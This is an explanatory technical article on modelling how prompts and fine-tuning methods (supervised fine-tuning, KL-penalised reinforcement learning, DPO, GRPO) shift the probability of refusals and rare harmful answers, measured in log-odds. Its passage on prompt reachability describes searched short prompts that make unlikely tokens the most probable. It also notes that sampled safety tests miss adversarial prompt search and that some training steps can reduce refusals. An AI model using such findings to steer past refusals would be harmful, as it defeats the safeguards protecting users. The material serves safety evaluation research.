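Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability in the light of evidence, shows why log-odds are a natural unit for the effect of a prompt. Let H be the hypothesis that the text is of a kind in which a refusal comes next, and H′ the hypothesis that it is of a kind in which the request is met. Let c be a cue, meaning any piece of text added to the prompt. Bayes' rule gives

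P(H | c) = P(c | H) × P(H) / P(c)

and the same formula holds for H′. Dividing the first by the second removes P(c), and taking logarithms turns the remaining products into sums:

log [P(H | c) / P(H′ | c)] = log [P(H) / P(H′)] + log [P(c | H) / P(c | H′)]

The log-odds after the cue equal the log-odds before it plus the cue's weight. The weight depends on how much more common the cue is in texts of the first kind. A cue that is 7.4 times as common there has a weight of two nats.

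A second cue d adds log [P(d | H, c) / P(d | H′, c)] to the log odds of H over H′. If c and d are independent given either hypothesis, c drops out of this expression, and d adds the same amount as it would alone.

In the refusal example, suppose that each cue adds two nats to the log-odds of "Sorry" against every other token:

| Cues | Sorry | Sure | The | Yes | Log-odds of Sorry against Sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
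| None | 83.9% | 11.4% | 4.2% | 0.6% | 2 |
| One | 97.5% | 1.8% | 0.7% | 0.09% | 4 |
| Two | 99.7% | 0.25% | 0.09% | 0.01% | 6 |

The first cue lowers the probability of "Sure" by 9.6 percentage points and the second by only 1.5, although they have the same weight. The second cue still cuts the remaining probability to about a seventh, so measuring in percentage points makes its effect look misleadingly small. A third cue would cut it to about a seventh again, and no number of these cues would bring it to zero.

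We can call any measured change in log-odds the weight of a cue, so assigning weights does not by itself make a claim about language models. The claim that the weights add can be tested with four prompts: one with neither cue, two with one cue each, and one with both. If the log-odds are 2, 4, 4 and 6, the weights add. If the last figure is 4.5 instead, the second cue added only 0.5 nats when the first was present, rather than 2, perhaps because it repeats the first in other words.

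### In-context learning as inference over hidden concepts

Worked examples are convenient cues because a tester can add them one at a time. A model can pick up a task from examples in its prompt alone, which researchers call in-context learning. In *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) describe a prompt that contains "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" and ends with "Marie Curie was". GPT-3 gives the highest probability to "Polish".

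Their explanation starts from pretraining. Each document has some hidden concept that runs through it, such as the format of a short biography, and a model that can work out the concept will predict the next token better. A prompt full of examples sets the same problem. The probability of an answer y is then an average over concepts, weighted by how well each one fits the prompt:

P(y | prompt) = Σ P(y | concept, prompt) × P(concept | prompt)

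Xie and colleagues proved that this works for an idealised model that has learned its training distribution perfectly. The training texts in the proof come from hidden Markov models, which are random processes that move between unobserved states and emit a token at each step. The weight of a wrong concept relative to the right one changes as exp(n × r), where n is the number of examples, so it shrinks exponentially if r is negative. For r to be negative, each example must supply more information about the concept than the model loses through the unnatural joins between examples, such as a jump from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi" that no ordinary biography would contain.

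They also trained small networks on about ten million tokens of artificial text generated from five concepts. Accuracy rose with the number and length of the examples in the prompt. In-context learning failed when the training text was random or had only one concept, and when the prompt used a concept absent from training. These results are good evidence that the networks selected among concepts they had already learned.

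The theory doesn't explain all the experimental results, though. With the smallest vocabulary, transformers (the networks behind current language models) with 12 and 16 layers predicted held-out text equally well, but scored 81.2% and 84.7% respectively on the in-context task. An LSTM, an older type of network, predicted the text slightly worse than either but scored 95.8%. If in-context learning depended only on how well a network had learned the training distribution, one wouldn't expect such a gap.

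*Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) similarly treats any prompt as an observation, from which the model infers what state of the world would have produced that text. A prompt can supply only text, not the facts behind it. For example, writing "New York Times" above an article doesn't ensure that the model predicts a page from the newspaper's website, because many other texts contain those words.

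### Do the predicted curves fit?

If models weigh examples as Bayes' rule says, it should be possible to predict how an answer's probability changes as examples accumulate. Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, derived such a curve. With two possible tasks, the probability of the demonstrated answer after n examples is

p(n) = [ρ₁P₁^(Kn+1) + ρ₂P₂^(Kn+1)] / [ρ₁P₁^(Kn) + ρ₂P₂^(Kn)]

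Here ρ₁ and ρ₂ are the probabilities of the two tasks before any examples, P₁ and P₂ are the probabilities of the demonstrated answer under each task, and K measures how much a model learns from one example.

Suppose the demonstrated task starts with a probability of 1%, the answer has a probability of 90% under that task and 30% under the other, and K is 1. Each example then triples the odds of the demonstrated task, adding 1.1 nats to its log odds. The task's probability rises from 1% to 45% after four examples and 98.5% after eight. The answer's probability rises from 30.6% to 57% and then 89.1%, and cannot exceed 90%.

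Every four examples raise the log-odds of the task by 4.4 nats. The log-odds of the answer rise by 1.1 nats with the first four examples, 1.8 with the next four and less than 0.1 with all later ones. Evidence can therefore be additive in the log-odds of a hidden concept, such as the task, without being additive in the log-odds of the answer, which is what a tester measures.

Arora and colleagues compared their curve with three others that have no Bayesian basis. They used Xie and colleagues' artificial data and then seven real models with between one billion and 405 billion parameters. The errors are root-mean-square errors divided by the average probability, so lower is better:

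| Test | Bayesian | Power law | Bounded power law | Logistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial data, fitted to the whole curve | 0.028 | 0.027 | 0.027 | 0.027 |
| Artificial data, predicted from the first 5% | 0.049 | 0.062 | 0.114 | 0.081 |
| Real models, fitted to the whole curve | 0.163 | 0.168 | 0.164 | 0.160 |

The Bayesian curve was clearly best at predicting the rest of a curve from its start on artificial data, but on real models most of the differences were not statistically significant. Arora and colleagues therefore say their results are compatible with Bayesian learning but do not prove it. The Bayesian curve's main advantage is that its parameters have a meaning, which also let the researchers treat fine-tuning as a change in the prior probability of a task.

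Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, worked directly in log-odds. They used sets of 1,000 questions asking whether the model would say a given statement. Each set corresponds to a persona that the model rarely adopts by default, such as a psychopathic one or one that believes life has no meaning. The prompt contained up to 128 questions with answers that matched the persona, and the researchers read the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" for a new question. They also varied activation steering, which means adding a fixed vector to the numbers inside the network to push it towards the persona. Their formula for the log-odds of the persona is

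log-odds = b + γN^(1−α) + a × m

The term b is the starting log-odds, N is the number of examples and m is the strength of the steering. The other letters are constants that the researchers fitted to the data. A positive α means that each new example adds less than the one before.

Invented values show the shape. Without steering, and with b = −6, γ = 1 and α = 0.5, the persona's probability changes like this:

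| Examples | Log-odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −6 | 0.25% |
| 9 | −3 | 4.7% |
| 36 | 0 | 50% |
| 81 | 3 | 95.3% |
| 144 | 6 | 99.75% |

The first nine examples raise the probability by less than five percentage points, and the next 27 raise it by 45. The log-odds show no such jump, and the first nine examples cover half the distance to even odds. A tester who stopped at nine and looked only at percentages could easily conclude that examples hardly affect the model.

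On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the formula's predictions for data left out of the fitting had an average correlation of 0.98 with the model's actual probabilities. Its predictions of how many examples it takes to reach even odds had a correlation of 0.97 with the observed numbers. The data left out came from other steering strengths, not from longer prompts. The results therefore show that the formula interpolates well between steering strengths, but they are weaker evidence that someone could test a model with ten examples and predict its behaviour with a hundred. Bigelow and colleagues also fitted average behaviour over many questions and considered only two-way choices, so the formula doesn't predict the reply to an individual request.

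### Objections to the Bayesian account

The cues in a real prompt are rarely independent. Two sentences from the same system prompt usually have the same purpose and often similar wording, so the second adds less information than it would alone. Similarly, the discount α in Bigelow and colleagues' formula would be zero if every example carried the same independent evidence. A nonzero α can reasonably be explained by examples partly repeating one another, but the size of the discount then comes from the data and not from Bayes' rule.

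The order of cues also matters, which it would not if their combined effect were a sum of independent weights. Xie and colleagues tested a small transformer on ten sets of four examples, with each set in all 24 possible orders. Its accuracy differed by 10–40% between orders of the same examples. If a tester measures the effect of a set of cues in only one order, the result may be partly due to that order.

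*Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (2024) raises a more basic objection by testing a property that every Bayesian learner has when the order of the data carries no information. If a model predicts heads with a probability of 60%, and we sample the next toss from that prediction and add it to the prompt, the new prediction may go up or down but should still average 60%. For example, it could rise to 64% after heads and fall to 54% after tails, because 0.6 × 0.64 + 0.4 × 0.54 = 0.6. The paper found that the property held over short runs of generated data but that predictions drifted over longer ones, and it concluded that in-context learning is not Bayesian.

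That is strong evidence against an exact version of the theory. A good fit to a curve can't outweigh it, because many different processes produce S-shaped curves and nothing in a transformer's design requires it to compute a probability for each hypothesis. The evidence counts less against the approximate version, since the drift appeared only over long runs. In practice, the sum of separately measured weights is a sensible first guess for the combined effect of several cues. The guess gets worse as the cues overlap or the prompt gets longer, and measuring the complete prompt is always safer.

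### How far a prompt can move the distribution

At a temperature of 1 without truncation, every token already has some probability, so the question is how much a prompt can raise it. In *What's the Magic Word?*, Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023) asked whether some prompt of at most ten tokens, placed before a fixed piece of text, could make a chosen token the most probable next one. They called such a token "reachable", a term from control theory, the branch of engineering that studies how far inputs can steer a system. The fixed texts came from Wikipedia, and a program searched for the prompts, which did not have to make sense.

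They tried three ways of choosing the target token. The figures are for Falcon-7b, a model with seven billion parameters:

| Target token | Reached with at most 10 tokens |
|---|---|
| The token that actually came next in the article | 97.2% |
| One of the model's own 75 most probable tokens | 89.4% |
| A token drawn evenly from the model's whole ranking | 46.4% |

The first row is the easiest case, because the real next token is often near the top already. The third row is the most relevant to rare answers. Suppose the top token has a probability of 50% and the target has one in a million. To make the target the most probable token, a prompt must shift the log-odds between them by more than 13 nats, which would take about seven independent cues of two nats each. Some of the least probable tokens became the most probable with four prompt tokens or fewer. Among the tokens the search reached,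 a low starting rank hardly affected how long the prompt had to be.

A low probability under one prompt is therefore poor evidence of a low probability under all prompts. But these results don't show that a short prompt can produce any answer. Bhargava and colleagues found no prompt for more than half of the evenly drawn tokens, though a failed search doesn't prove that no prompt exists, so their success percentages are minimums. They also tested only single tokens, on models that are now old, while a harmful answer needs hundreds of suitable tokens in a row.

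Bhargava and colleagues also proved a limit on what prompts can do to a single attention layer, the part of a transformer that moves information between tokens. No prompt of k tokens can produce certain outputs, because the fixed text shifts the layer's output too far from them. The shift that a prompt can overcome grows in proportion to k, so longer prompts leave fewer outputs impossible. The proof doesn't cover a full multilayer network. *When control meets large language models* (2026), a survey, describes much the same state of knowledge three years later: searches give a lower bound on what prompts can reach, and theory gives an upper bound for attention alone.

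Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026), in *GenCtrl*, studied whole replies in a dialogue instead of single tokens. They sort replies into categories, such as toxic and non-toxic, and sample prompts from a chosen collection to see which categories appear. With N categories, a sample of

m ≥ max(N, log(δ/N) / log(1 − p))

is enough to find, with a confidence of 1 − δ, every category that appears with a probability of at least p. For two categories, 95% confidence and p = 1%, that means 368 samples. For p = 0.001%, it means about 369,000.

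They found that models were seldom fully controllable even on simple tasks, meaning that prompts often could not produce every desired category from every starting point. They sampled prompts and looked at complete replies, whereas Bhargava and colleagues searched for the single best prompt and needed only one token from the model, so the two findings need not conflict.

The difference matters for safety claims. If none of the 368 samples is toxic, the tester can say that toxic replies are rare for prompts drawn from that collection. The guarantee doesn't cover someone who searches for an unusual prompt, because that person isn't drawing from the collection.

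### Telling a model not to say something

Developers often use a prompt to forbid a word or topic. The instruction usually has to mention the word it forbids, and in ordinary text a word that has appeared once is more likely to appear again. An instruction to avoid a word therefore also gives the model a cue to use it.

Rana tested the combined effect on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with 2,500 questions that each have an obvious one-word answer, such as what the capital of France is. The model answered each question in one word. Rana measured the probability of the obvious answer, then added an instruction forbidding it and sampled sixteen replies. The forbidden word still appeared in 5% of replies when its original probability was below 20%, and in 44% when it was at least 80%.

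The fitted curve gives the log-odds of a violation as −2.95 + 2.76 × P₀, where P₀ is the original probability. It closely matches the averages for five groups of questions but predicts individual replies poorly.

Rana then divided the questions by whether greedy decoding under the instruction produced the forbidden word, and compared the average fall in the word's probability:

| Original probability | Instruction worked | Instruction failed |
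|---|---|---|
| At least 80% | 0.90 | 0.19 |
| Below 20% | 0.02 | −0.41 (a rise) |

Part of this gap is inevitable, because greedy decoding can produce the word only if the word remains probable. The rise in the lower right corner is more surprising. It comes from 62 questions, compared with 942 in the same range where the instruction worked, so the instruction does sometimes backfire, but this is uncommon. Across all questions, the instruction raised the word's probability in 27% of failures and 13% of successes. In most failures, the instruction lowered the probability, but not by enough.

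Falls in probability are hard to compare between the two rows because a word that starts at 2.1% can't lose more than 2.1 percentage points. A fall from 2.1% to 0.1% is a change of 3.1 nats in log-odds, while a fall from 95% to 76% is nearly ten times as large in probability but only 1.8 nats in log-odds. Comparing log-odds for each question would better show whether instructions work less well on probable words.

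Rana's results also show that scoring only the first token can mislead. For the probable words that the instruction suppressed, the probability of the complete word fell by 90 percentage points, to at most 10%, but the first token still had an average probability of 22%. Presumably the model had switched to other words that begin with the same token.

The sampled replies have a different weakness, because Rana used top-p sampling with a threshold of 0.9, which can exclude a word once the instruction has made it improbable. The counts therefore can't be used to measure how much probability the word keeps when the instruction works, which is what matters for a rare harmful answer. The one-word format also made the task unusually hard, because the model couldn't rephrase its answer to avoid the forbidden word.

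People told not to think of a white bear tend to think of one, and other researchers have looked for a similar effect in language models. *Don't Think of the White Bear* (2025) reports such a rebound in log-probabilities, but only in English and only for single-token concepts. *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models* (2026) measured how easily a concept could be recovered from a model's internal activations. Recovery was easiest when the prompt simply mentioned the concept, somewhat harder when the prompt included an instruction to suppress it, and far harder when the concept was absent. The paper reports no consistent evidence that an instruction to suppress a concept made it stronger than a plain mention did.

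These findings are compatible because they compare the instruction with different prompts. Telling a model not to use a word can leave the concept more active inside the network than a prompt that never mentions the word, and can occasionally make the word more likely. But the concept is usually less active than it is when a prompt mentions the word for some other reason. Rana suggests that instructions might work better if they avoid naming the forbidden word. A tester can check this by measuring the word's probability under three prompts: one without an instruction, one that names the word, and one that describes what to avoid without naming it.

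## Predicting what fine-tuning should change

Each fine-tuning method adjusts a model's weights to lower a loss or raise a reward. A tester can use that loss or reward to work out the ideal distribution, predict how far training should move the probability of an answer, and compare the prediction with a measurement. These predictions assume, for simplicity, that training can set the logits in one context freely.

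### Supervised fine-tuning

In supervised fine-tuning, the loss for one token is the negative log-probability of the target t, the token that comes next in the example reply. Since log p(t) = z(t) − log Σ exp(z(u)), differentiating with respect to each logit gives

∂L/∂z(t) = p(t) − 1

∂L/∂z(v) = p(v) for every other token v

Training moves each logit against its gradient, by an amount that depends on a step size called the learning rate. In the refusal example, let the target be "Sorry" and the learning rate 1. The first step raises the logit of "Sorry" by 0.161 and lowers those of "Sure", "The" and "Yes" by 0.114, 0.042 and 0.006. Repeating the step on the same example gives:

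| Steps | Sorry | Sure | The | Yes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 83.9% | 11.4% | 4.2% | 0.57% |
| 1 | 87.0% | 8.9% | 3.5% | 0.50% |
| 10 | 95.3% | 3.0% | 1.5% | 0.26% |
| 100 | 99.3% | 0.36% | 0.25% | 0.06% |
| 1,000 | 99.93% | 0.033% | 0.028% | 0.010% |

The push on "Sorry" is always one minus its probability, so it shrinks as training raises that probability. After 100 steps, the push is only 0.007. From there, multiplying the number of steps by ten cuts the total probability of the other tokens to about a tenth. That total would reach zero only if the gap between the logits became infinite, so any finite amount of training leaves the other tokens with some probability.

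Rare tokens also fall by the smallest factor. After 1,000 steps, "Sure" has fallen to about 1/340 of its original probability, but the rarer "Yes" only to about 1/54. Training hardly lowers the logit of an already rare token, so its probability falls mainly because the logit of "Sorry" rises.

If the examples disagree, the average gradient for a token is p(v) − f(v), where f(v) is the share of examples in which v comes next. It is zero when the model's probabilities match those shares. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) proves this for a simplified model that learns to find routes through a network. So if 2% of the replies in a set of refusals begin with "Sure" by mistake, the ideal result is a model that begins 2% of its replies with "Sure", and longer training doesn't help. The paper's theorem allows any distribution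 for contexts that never occur in the training data.

### Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty

In reinforcement learning, each completion y that the model writes earns a reward r(y). Developers often subtract a penalty for moving away from a reference model, usually the model as it was when this stage began. Let P₀ be that model's distribution, P the distribution during training and β the strength of the penalty. Training then tries to maximise

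J(P) = Σ P(y) r(y) − β D(P‖P₀)

The maximum has a simple form, which one can guess and then check:

P*(y) = P₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Here Z is the sum of the numerators over all completions. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r(y) = β log[P*(y)/P₀(y)] + β log Z. If one puts this in place of r(y) in the objective, the terms in P₀ cancel and leave

J(P) = β log Z − β D(P‖P*)

The first term doesn't depend on P, and the divergence in the second is zero only when P equals P*. The best distribution is therefore P*, the base distribution multiplied by exp(reward/β) and rescaled to sum to 1.

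Suppose "Sorry" earns a reward of 1 and the other three first tokens earn nothing:

| β | Nats added to "Sorry" | Sorry | Sure | Yes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0 | 83.9% | 11.4% | 0.57% |
| 1 | 1 | 93.4% | 4.7% | 0.23% |
| 0.25 | 4 | 99.65% | 0.25% | 0.012% |
| 0.1 | 10 | 99.999% | 6 in a million | 3 in ten million |
| 0.05 | 20 | almost 100% | 3 in ten billion | 1 in 72 billion |

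These are realistic values of β. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) used values from 0.05 to 1 in an experiment on mathematics problems with rewards of 0 and 1. Across that range, the same reward leaves "Sure" anywhere from fairly common to practically unobservable.

In log-odds, the optimum takes the same form as the effect of a cue in a prompt:

log [P*(a) / P*(b)] = log [P₀(a) / P₀(b)] + [r(a) − r(b)] / β

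With β = 0.25, training adds four nats to the log-odds of "Sorry" against every other token, the same as the two independent cues of two nats each did together. A reader can't tell from the four probabilities alone whether a developer trained the model or added instructions to the prompt that had the same effect.

The log-odds between two unrewarded tokens don't change, so "Sure" remains 20 times as probable as "Yes" at every value of β, whereas 1,000 steps of supervised fine-tuning reduce that ratio to about 3. A tester who can read log-probabilities could use this difference to check which prediction a model fits better, although other effects of training may obscure it.

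When the reward depends on the whole reply, the optimum changes later tokens as well. With the invented rates of harmful continuations from before, a reward of 1 for every harmless reply, and β = 0.25, the total rate of harmful replies falls from 11.7% to 0.24%. But "Sure" still begins 1.5% of replies, six times as many as when the reward was for "Sorry". This is because only 14% of the replies that begin with "Sure" are now harmful, down from 90%. A tester who tracked only the first token would underestimate the effect of this training.

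### The optimum as a Bayesian posterior

The formula for the optimum looks like Bayes' rule, and Korbak, Perez and Buckley argue in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) that this is the best way to understand it. The base model is the prior. The reward supplies the evidence, because exp(r(y)/β) acts as the probability that completion y is acceptable. The fine-tuned model should then match the posterior, the distribution of the base model's completions given that they are acceptable.

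A probability can't exceed 1, so this reading requires rewards of zero or less. We can shift the rewards to meet this requirement because adding the same constant to all of them leaves the optimum unchanged. In the refusal example, "Sorry" would get a reward of 0 and the others −1. With β = 0.25, the probability of being acceptable is then 1 for "Sorry" and exp(−4), or 1.8%, for each of the others. Bayes' rule gives "Sorry" a posterior probability of 0.839 / (0.839 + 0.161 × 0.018) = 99.65%, as in the table.

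Without the penalty, the best distribution puts all its probability on the completion with the highest reward, or on several if they tie. Korbak and colleagues call this distribution collapse and stress that it doesn't come from a bad reward or too little exploration. If one refusal scored slightly higher than all others, the ideal model would always give that refusal, even if the scores were accurate. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise attributes the pressure toward collapse to the objective itself and describes the penalty as an opposing force that needs careful tuning.

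Korbak and colleagues point out some of the gaps in the Bayesian view. The posterior may be a distribution that no setting of the network's weights can produce. They also could not explain why, in experiments, the average reward during training rises roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. The optimum has this property if the base model's rewards follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ. The average reward then rises by σ²/β and the divergence is σ²/(2β²), so the gain is σ times the square root of twice the divergence. This only partly explains the finding, because it compares optima at different values of β, whereas a training run keeps β fixed and may never reach its optimum.

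### What the optimum keeps and what it cannot add

Dividing the optimum by the base distribution gives P*(y)/P₀(y) = exp(r(y)/β)/Z. If all rewards are finite, this ratio is neither zero nor infinite, so exactly the same completions have nonzero probability at the optimum as in the base model. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) formally states that no completion the base model could produce falls to zero probability, and concludes that the penalty prevents collapse. That conclusion is too strong for practical purposes, because a nonzero probability can be as small as one in 72 billion.

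If rewards lie between 0 and 1, ideal fine-tuning can raise or lower a completion's probability by at most a factor of exp(1/β), which is about 55 for β = 0.25 and about 22,000 for β = 0.1. If the base model gives a harmful answer once in 1,000 replies and β is 0.1, the ideal fine-tuned model would still give it at least once in 22 million replies.

The claim that training adds nothing also needs qualification. Strictly speaking, a base model can produce any text, so the starting probability is what matters. If the base model would write a correct proof once in 10³⁰ attempts, training with β = 0.1 could make that proof at most 22,000 times as likely, which is still too rare for anyone to ever see it.

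Reducing a text's probability to exactly zero would require an infinitely negative reward. Korbak and colleagues describe such a target distribution for a system that must never produce a curse word. It multiplies the base probability of each text by 1 if the text is acceptable and by 0 if it isn't, then rescales the results to sum to 1. Fine-tuning can only approach this distribution, but we can sample from it exactly by drawing replies from the base model until one passes a filter, provided that the filter makes no mistakes.

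### Direct preference optimisation

Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, aims at the same optimum without a separate reward model and without sampling from the model during training. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from pairs of answers to the same prompt, in which people have marked one answer as better. They assume the Bradley–Terry model, a standard model of comparisons, in which the probability that people prefer answer w to answer l is

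σ(r(w) − r(l)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x))

The rearranged formula for the optimum gives r(y) = β log[P*(y)/P₀(y)] + β log Z. In the difference between two rewards, the term with Z cancels, and what remains contains only probabilities that the two models can calculate. The loss for one pair is the negative log-probability of the recorded preference:

L = −log σ( β log[P(w)/P₀(w)] − β log[P(l)/P₀(l)] )

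The expression inside σ is β times the change in the log-odds of w against l since training began. Suppose 73.1% of people prefer the answer "Sorry" to "Sure", which corresponds to a reward gap of 1. With β = 0.25, the average loss is lowest when the log-odds have risen by four nats, from 2 to 6, the same increase as in reinforcement learning.

The agreement depends on people having mixed preferences. If everyone prefers "Sorry", no finite reward gap fits the data, and the loss keeps falling as the log-odds grow. This is a realistic worry because a data set with one label per pair makes every pair look unanimous. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) likewise notes that the model that minimises DPO's loss on actual data need not stay near the reference model and may give all the probability to one answer. It contrasts DPO with identity preference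 optimisation, whose squared loss penalises a change in log-odds that overshoots a fixed target.

As in supervised fine-tuning, the push in DPO weakens as training proceeds. Its size is proportional to σ of minus the expression in the loss. This factor starts at 0.5 and, with β = 0.25, falls to 0.27 when the gap between the two answers' log-probabilities has grown by four nats, and to 0.007 when it has grown by twenty. A finite run therefore leaves the rejected answer some probability even when the ideal value is zero. The loss also constrains only the difference between the two answers, so both can become less probable, an effect known as likelihood displacement.

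### Early stopping and shared weights

Real training stops when the developer runs out of time or money, or when test scores stop improving, which may be long before the optimum. Rafailov and colleagues found some evidence of this when they trained GPT-2-large to write positive film reviews, in 22 runs with different settings, and measured the reward and the KL divergence from the starting model. DPO achieved more reward than PPO, a common reinforcement learning method, at every level of divergence, even when PPO was trained on the true reward. Both methods have the same optimum, and no distribution can achieve more reward than the optimum at the same divergence. So PPO must have fallen short of the optimum, and DPO may have too, though by less.

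If a developer has published β and the rewards, a tester can check how much of the predicted change training produced. With β = 0.25 and a reward gap of 1, the predicted change is four nats. A measured change of two nats would suggest that training went about halfway, or that something other than the reward also changed the distribution.

Shared weights are a more serious problem for the predictions, because training on one request also changes the replies to others. In the opening example, the harmful request had the context vector (2, 1) and the harmless yes-or-no question had (1, −1). Suppose supervised fine-tuning on the harmful request changes only the token vectors. The gradient for each token vector is the gradient for its logit multiplied by the context vector, so the token's logit in any other context moves in proportion to the inner product of the two context vectors. The inner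 product of (2, 1) with itself is 5, and with (1, −1) it is 1. Each logit for the harmless question therefore moves a fifth as far as the same token's logit for the harmful request. After the thousand steps in the first table, the probability that the model answers the harmless question with "Sorry" rises from 10% to 21%, even though the training data never included that question.

In a real network, fine-tuning changes every layer, so two vectors are not enough to predict these side effects. A prediction for one context is therefore at best a guide to the contexts that training covered. The model's next-token probabilities may hardly change for requests that share little with the training examples.

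### How often developers drop the KL penalty

The optimum with a penalty is also little help in predicting a model trained without one. Training without the penalty is now common for reasoning models, though far from universal. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of attempts to replicate that reasoning model, names six open projects that left the penalty out (Open-Reasoner-Zero, DAPO, Dr. GRPO, SRPO, MiMo and Skywork-OR1) and two that kept it (Light-R1 and Logic-RL). The Skywork-OR1 team tried both. With the penalty, the model's divergence from the reference soon fell towards zero and its score on a mathematics competition stopped rising.

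Later work is just as divided. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) still describes the penalty as typical when a program checks the answers, while Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The Choice of Divergence*, treat training with and without it as the two standard options. Among papers from 2026:

- *Learning When to Think* (2026) sets β to zero throughout, because the penalty would discourage behaviour that the starting model rarely shows.
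- *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) argues that the penalty may be unnecessary when a program can verify the answers.
- *iGRPO* (2026) keeps a penalty on every token.
- *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (2026) uses it for tasks with checkable answers but leaves it out of its main runs on other tasks.
- Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, compares 20 released models with the ones they started from. DeepScaleR, Open-RS3 and STILL-3 had a penalty in training, while AceReason-Nemotron-7B and Polaris-4B did not.

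These are open recipes, mostly for mathematics, and not a random sample. They are weak evidence about safety training, where the reward often comes from a model that imitates human judgements. With that kind of reward, the penalty also keeps the fine-tuned model close to the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate, as Rafailov and colleagues explain. This matters less when a program checks the answers.

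Dropping the penalty can also make training unstable. In small experiments that trained models from scratch, *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) found that errors increased during training without the penalty when the only reward came at the end of each sequence. But its penalty measured the distance from a recent snapshot of the model, not a fixed base, so it wouldn't have kept the final model near its starting point.

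Without a penalty, the prediction for the refusal example is the same as for supervised fine-tuning. If only "Sorry" earns a reward, the average push on each logit is the supervised push multiplied by the current probability of "Sorry", so the model passes through the same distributions as in the first table, but a little more slowly at first. Wang and colleagues prove more generally that, with rewards of 0 and 1, each round of training is equivalent to supervised fine-tuning on the model's own correct answers.

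They also tested the penalty on a very small transformer that had to find routes through a network of 100 nodes. Without the penalty, the model reached 100% accuracy on the training problems, but it found fewer and fewer different routes and ended with one for each problem. Adding the penalty preserved more routes but led to more mistakes. The direction of the effect agrees with the theory, although a transformer that small can't show how large the effect would be in a language model.

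### When the penalty is not the one in the formula

Developers who report a value of β may still not be training towards the optimum derived above. Software has to estimate the KL divergence from sampled completions, and Shah and colleagues showed that an accurate estimate can still give the wrong gradient, depending on where the program uses it. If the program subtracts the average log-ratio, log[P(y)/P₀(y)], from the reward, the gradient is right. If it puts the same quantity directly into the loss, the penalty's gradient averages to zero, so the penalty adds noise without pulling the model back towards the reference.

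GRPO, a widely used method that scores each reply against others to the same prompt, puts a different estimate into the loss. For a single token, the average gradient is that of D(P₀‖P) instead of D(P‖P₀). One can work out where training would then settle:

P(v) = β P₀(v) / (β + r̄ − r(v))

Here r̄ is the average reward at that point. In the refusal example, "Sure" ends up at 2.3% for β = 0.25 and 1.0% for β = 0.1. Under the intended penalty, it ends up at 0.25% and 6 in a million, respectively. Lowering β does little to suppress "Sure" because D(P₀‖P) heavily penalises losing anything the base model often produced. GRPO also rescales the rewards within each group of replies, so the figures for a real run would differ.

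Shah and colleagues trained two models, with seven and eight billion parameters, using several versions of the penalty. The version with the correct gradient performed best on mathematics and on science questions outside the training data. GRPO's version was stable but did less well, and training with some of the others became unstable or collapsed. To predict a rare answer's probability, a tester needs the training code as well as the published β, because in this example the choice of estimate changes the predicted probability by a factor of more than a thousand.

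## Unintended shifts of probability during training

Rewarding or penalising some of a model's answers also changes the probabilities of its other answers. Penalising a rare answer can make the most likely answer even more likely and almost all others less likely. Teaching a model to prefer one refusal to another can make it comply more often. Rewarding all correct answers equally can lead it to give only one of them.

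### The squeezing effect

Some training methods make an answer less likely by running a supervised fine-tuning step in reverse. DPO does this to the rejected answer in each pair. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) notes that these reversed steps also occur in GRPO and in unlearning, fine-tuning meant to remove particular knowledge from a model.

A reversed step of size s against token y lowers the logit of y by s × (1 − p(y)) and raises the logit of every other token v by s × p(v). The most probable token therefore gets the largest rise. In the refusal example, a step of size 2 against the rare "Yes" has a very different effect from the same step against "Sorry":

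| First token | Before | Step against "Yes" | Step against "Sorry" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorry | 83.9% | 96.0% | 75.8% |
| Sure | 11.4% | 3.0% | 17.8% |
| The | 4.2% | 1.0% | 5.7% |
| Yes | 0.57% | 0.017% | 0.71% |

The training step that penalises "Yes" raises the probability of "Sorry" by 12.1 percentage points. "Yes" had a probability of only 0.57% before the step, so nearly all of the increase comes from "Sure" and "The", which the step did not penalise. When the step penalises "Sorry" instead, all the other tokens rise in probability.

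For a small step, one can work out which tokens gain by differentiating the softmax. A token v other than y becomes more likely only if

p(v) + p(y) > Σ p(u)²

The sum on the right is the chance that two draws from the distribution give the same token, which is 0.72 here. If y is "Yes", only "Sorry" passes the test. If y is "Sorry", its probability of 0.839 already exceeds 0.72, so every other token passes. The effect is strongest when training pushes down a rare answer and the distribution is already peaked, because the peak makes the right side large and the rare answer makes the left side small.

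Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, named this the squeezing effect. They proved that when training changes only the model's last layer, the penalised token always loses probability and the most probable of the other tokens always gains. The remaining tokens tend to lose probability too, but they describe this only as a trend because it depends on the shape of the distribution. If all tokens start out equally likely, for example, the probability taken from the penalised token spreads evenly over the others.

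In the example, the squeeze helps safety because the most likely token begins a refusal. If "Sorry" and "Sure" swapped logits, the same step against "Yes" would raise "Sure" to 96.0% and cut "Sorry" from 11.4% to 3.0%. Penalising one rare harmful opening would then make refusals about a quarter as common as before.

### Evidence for squeezing in language models

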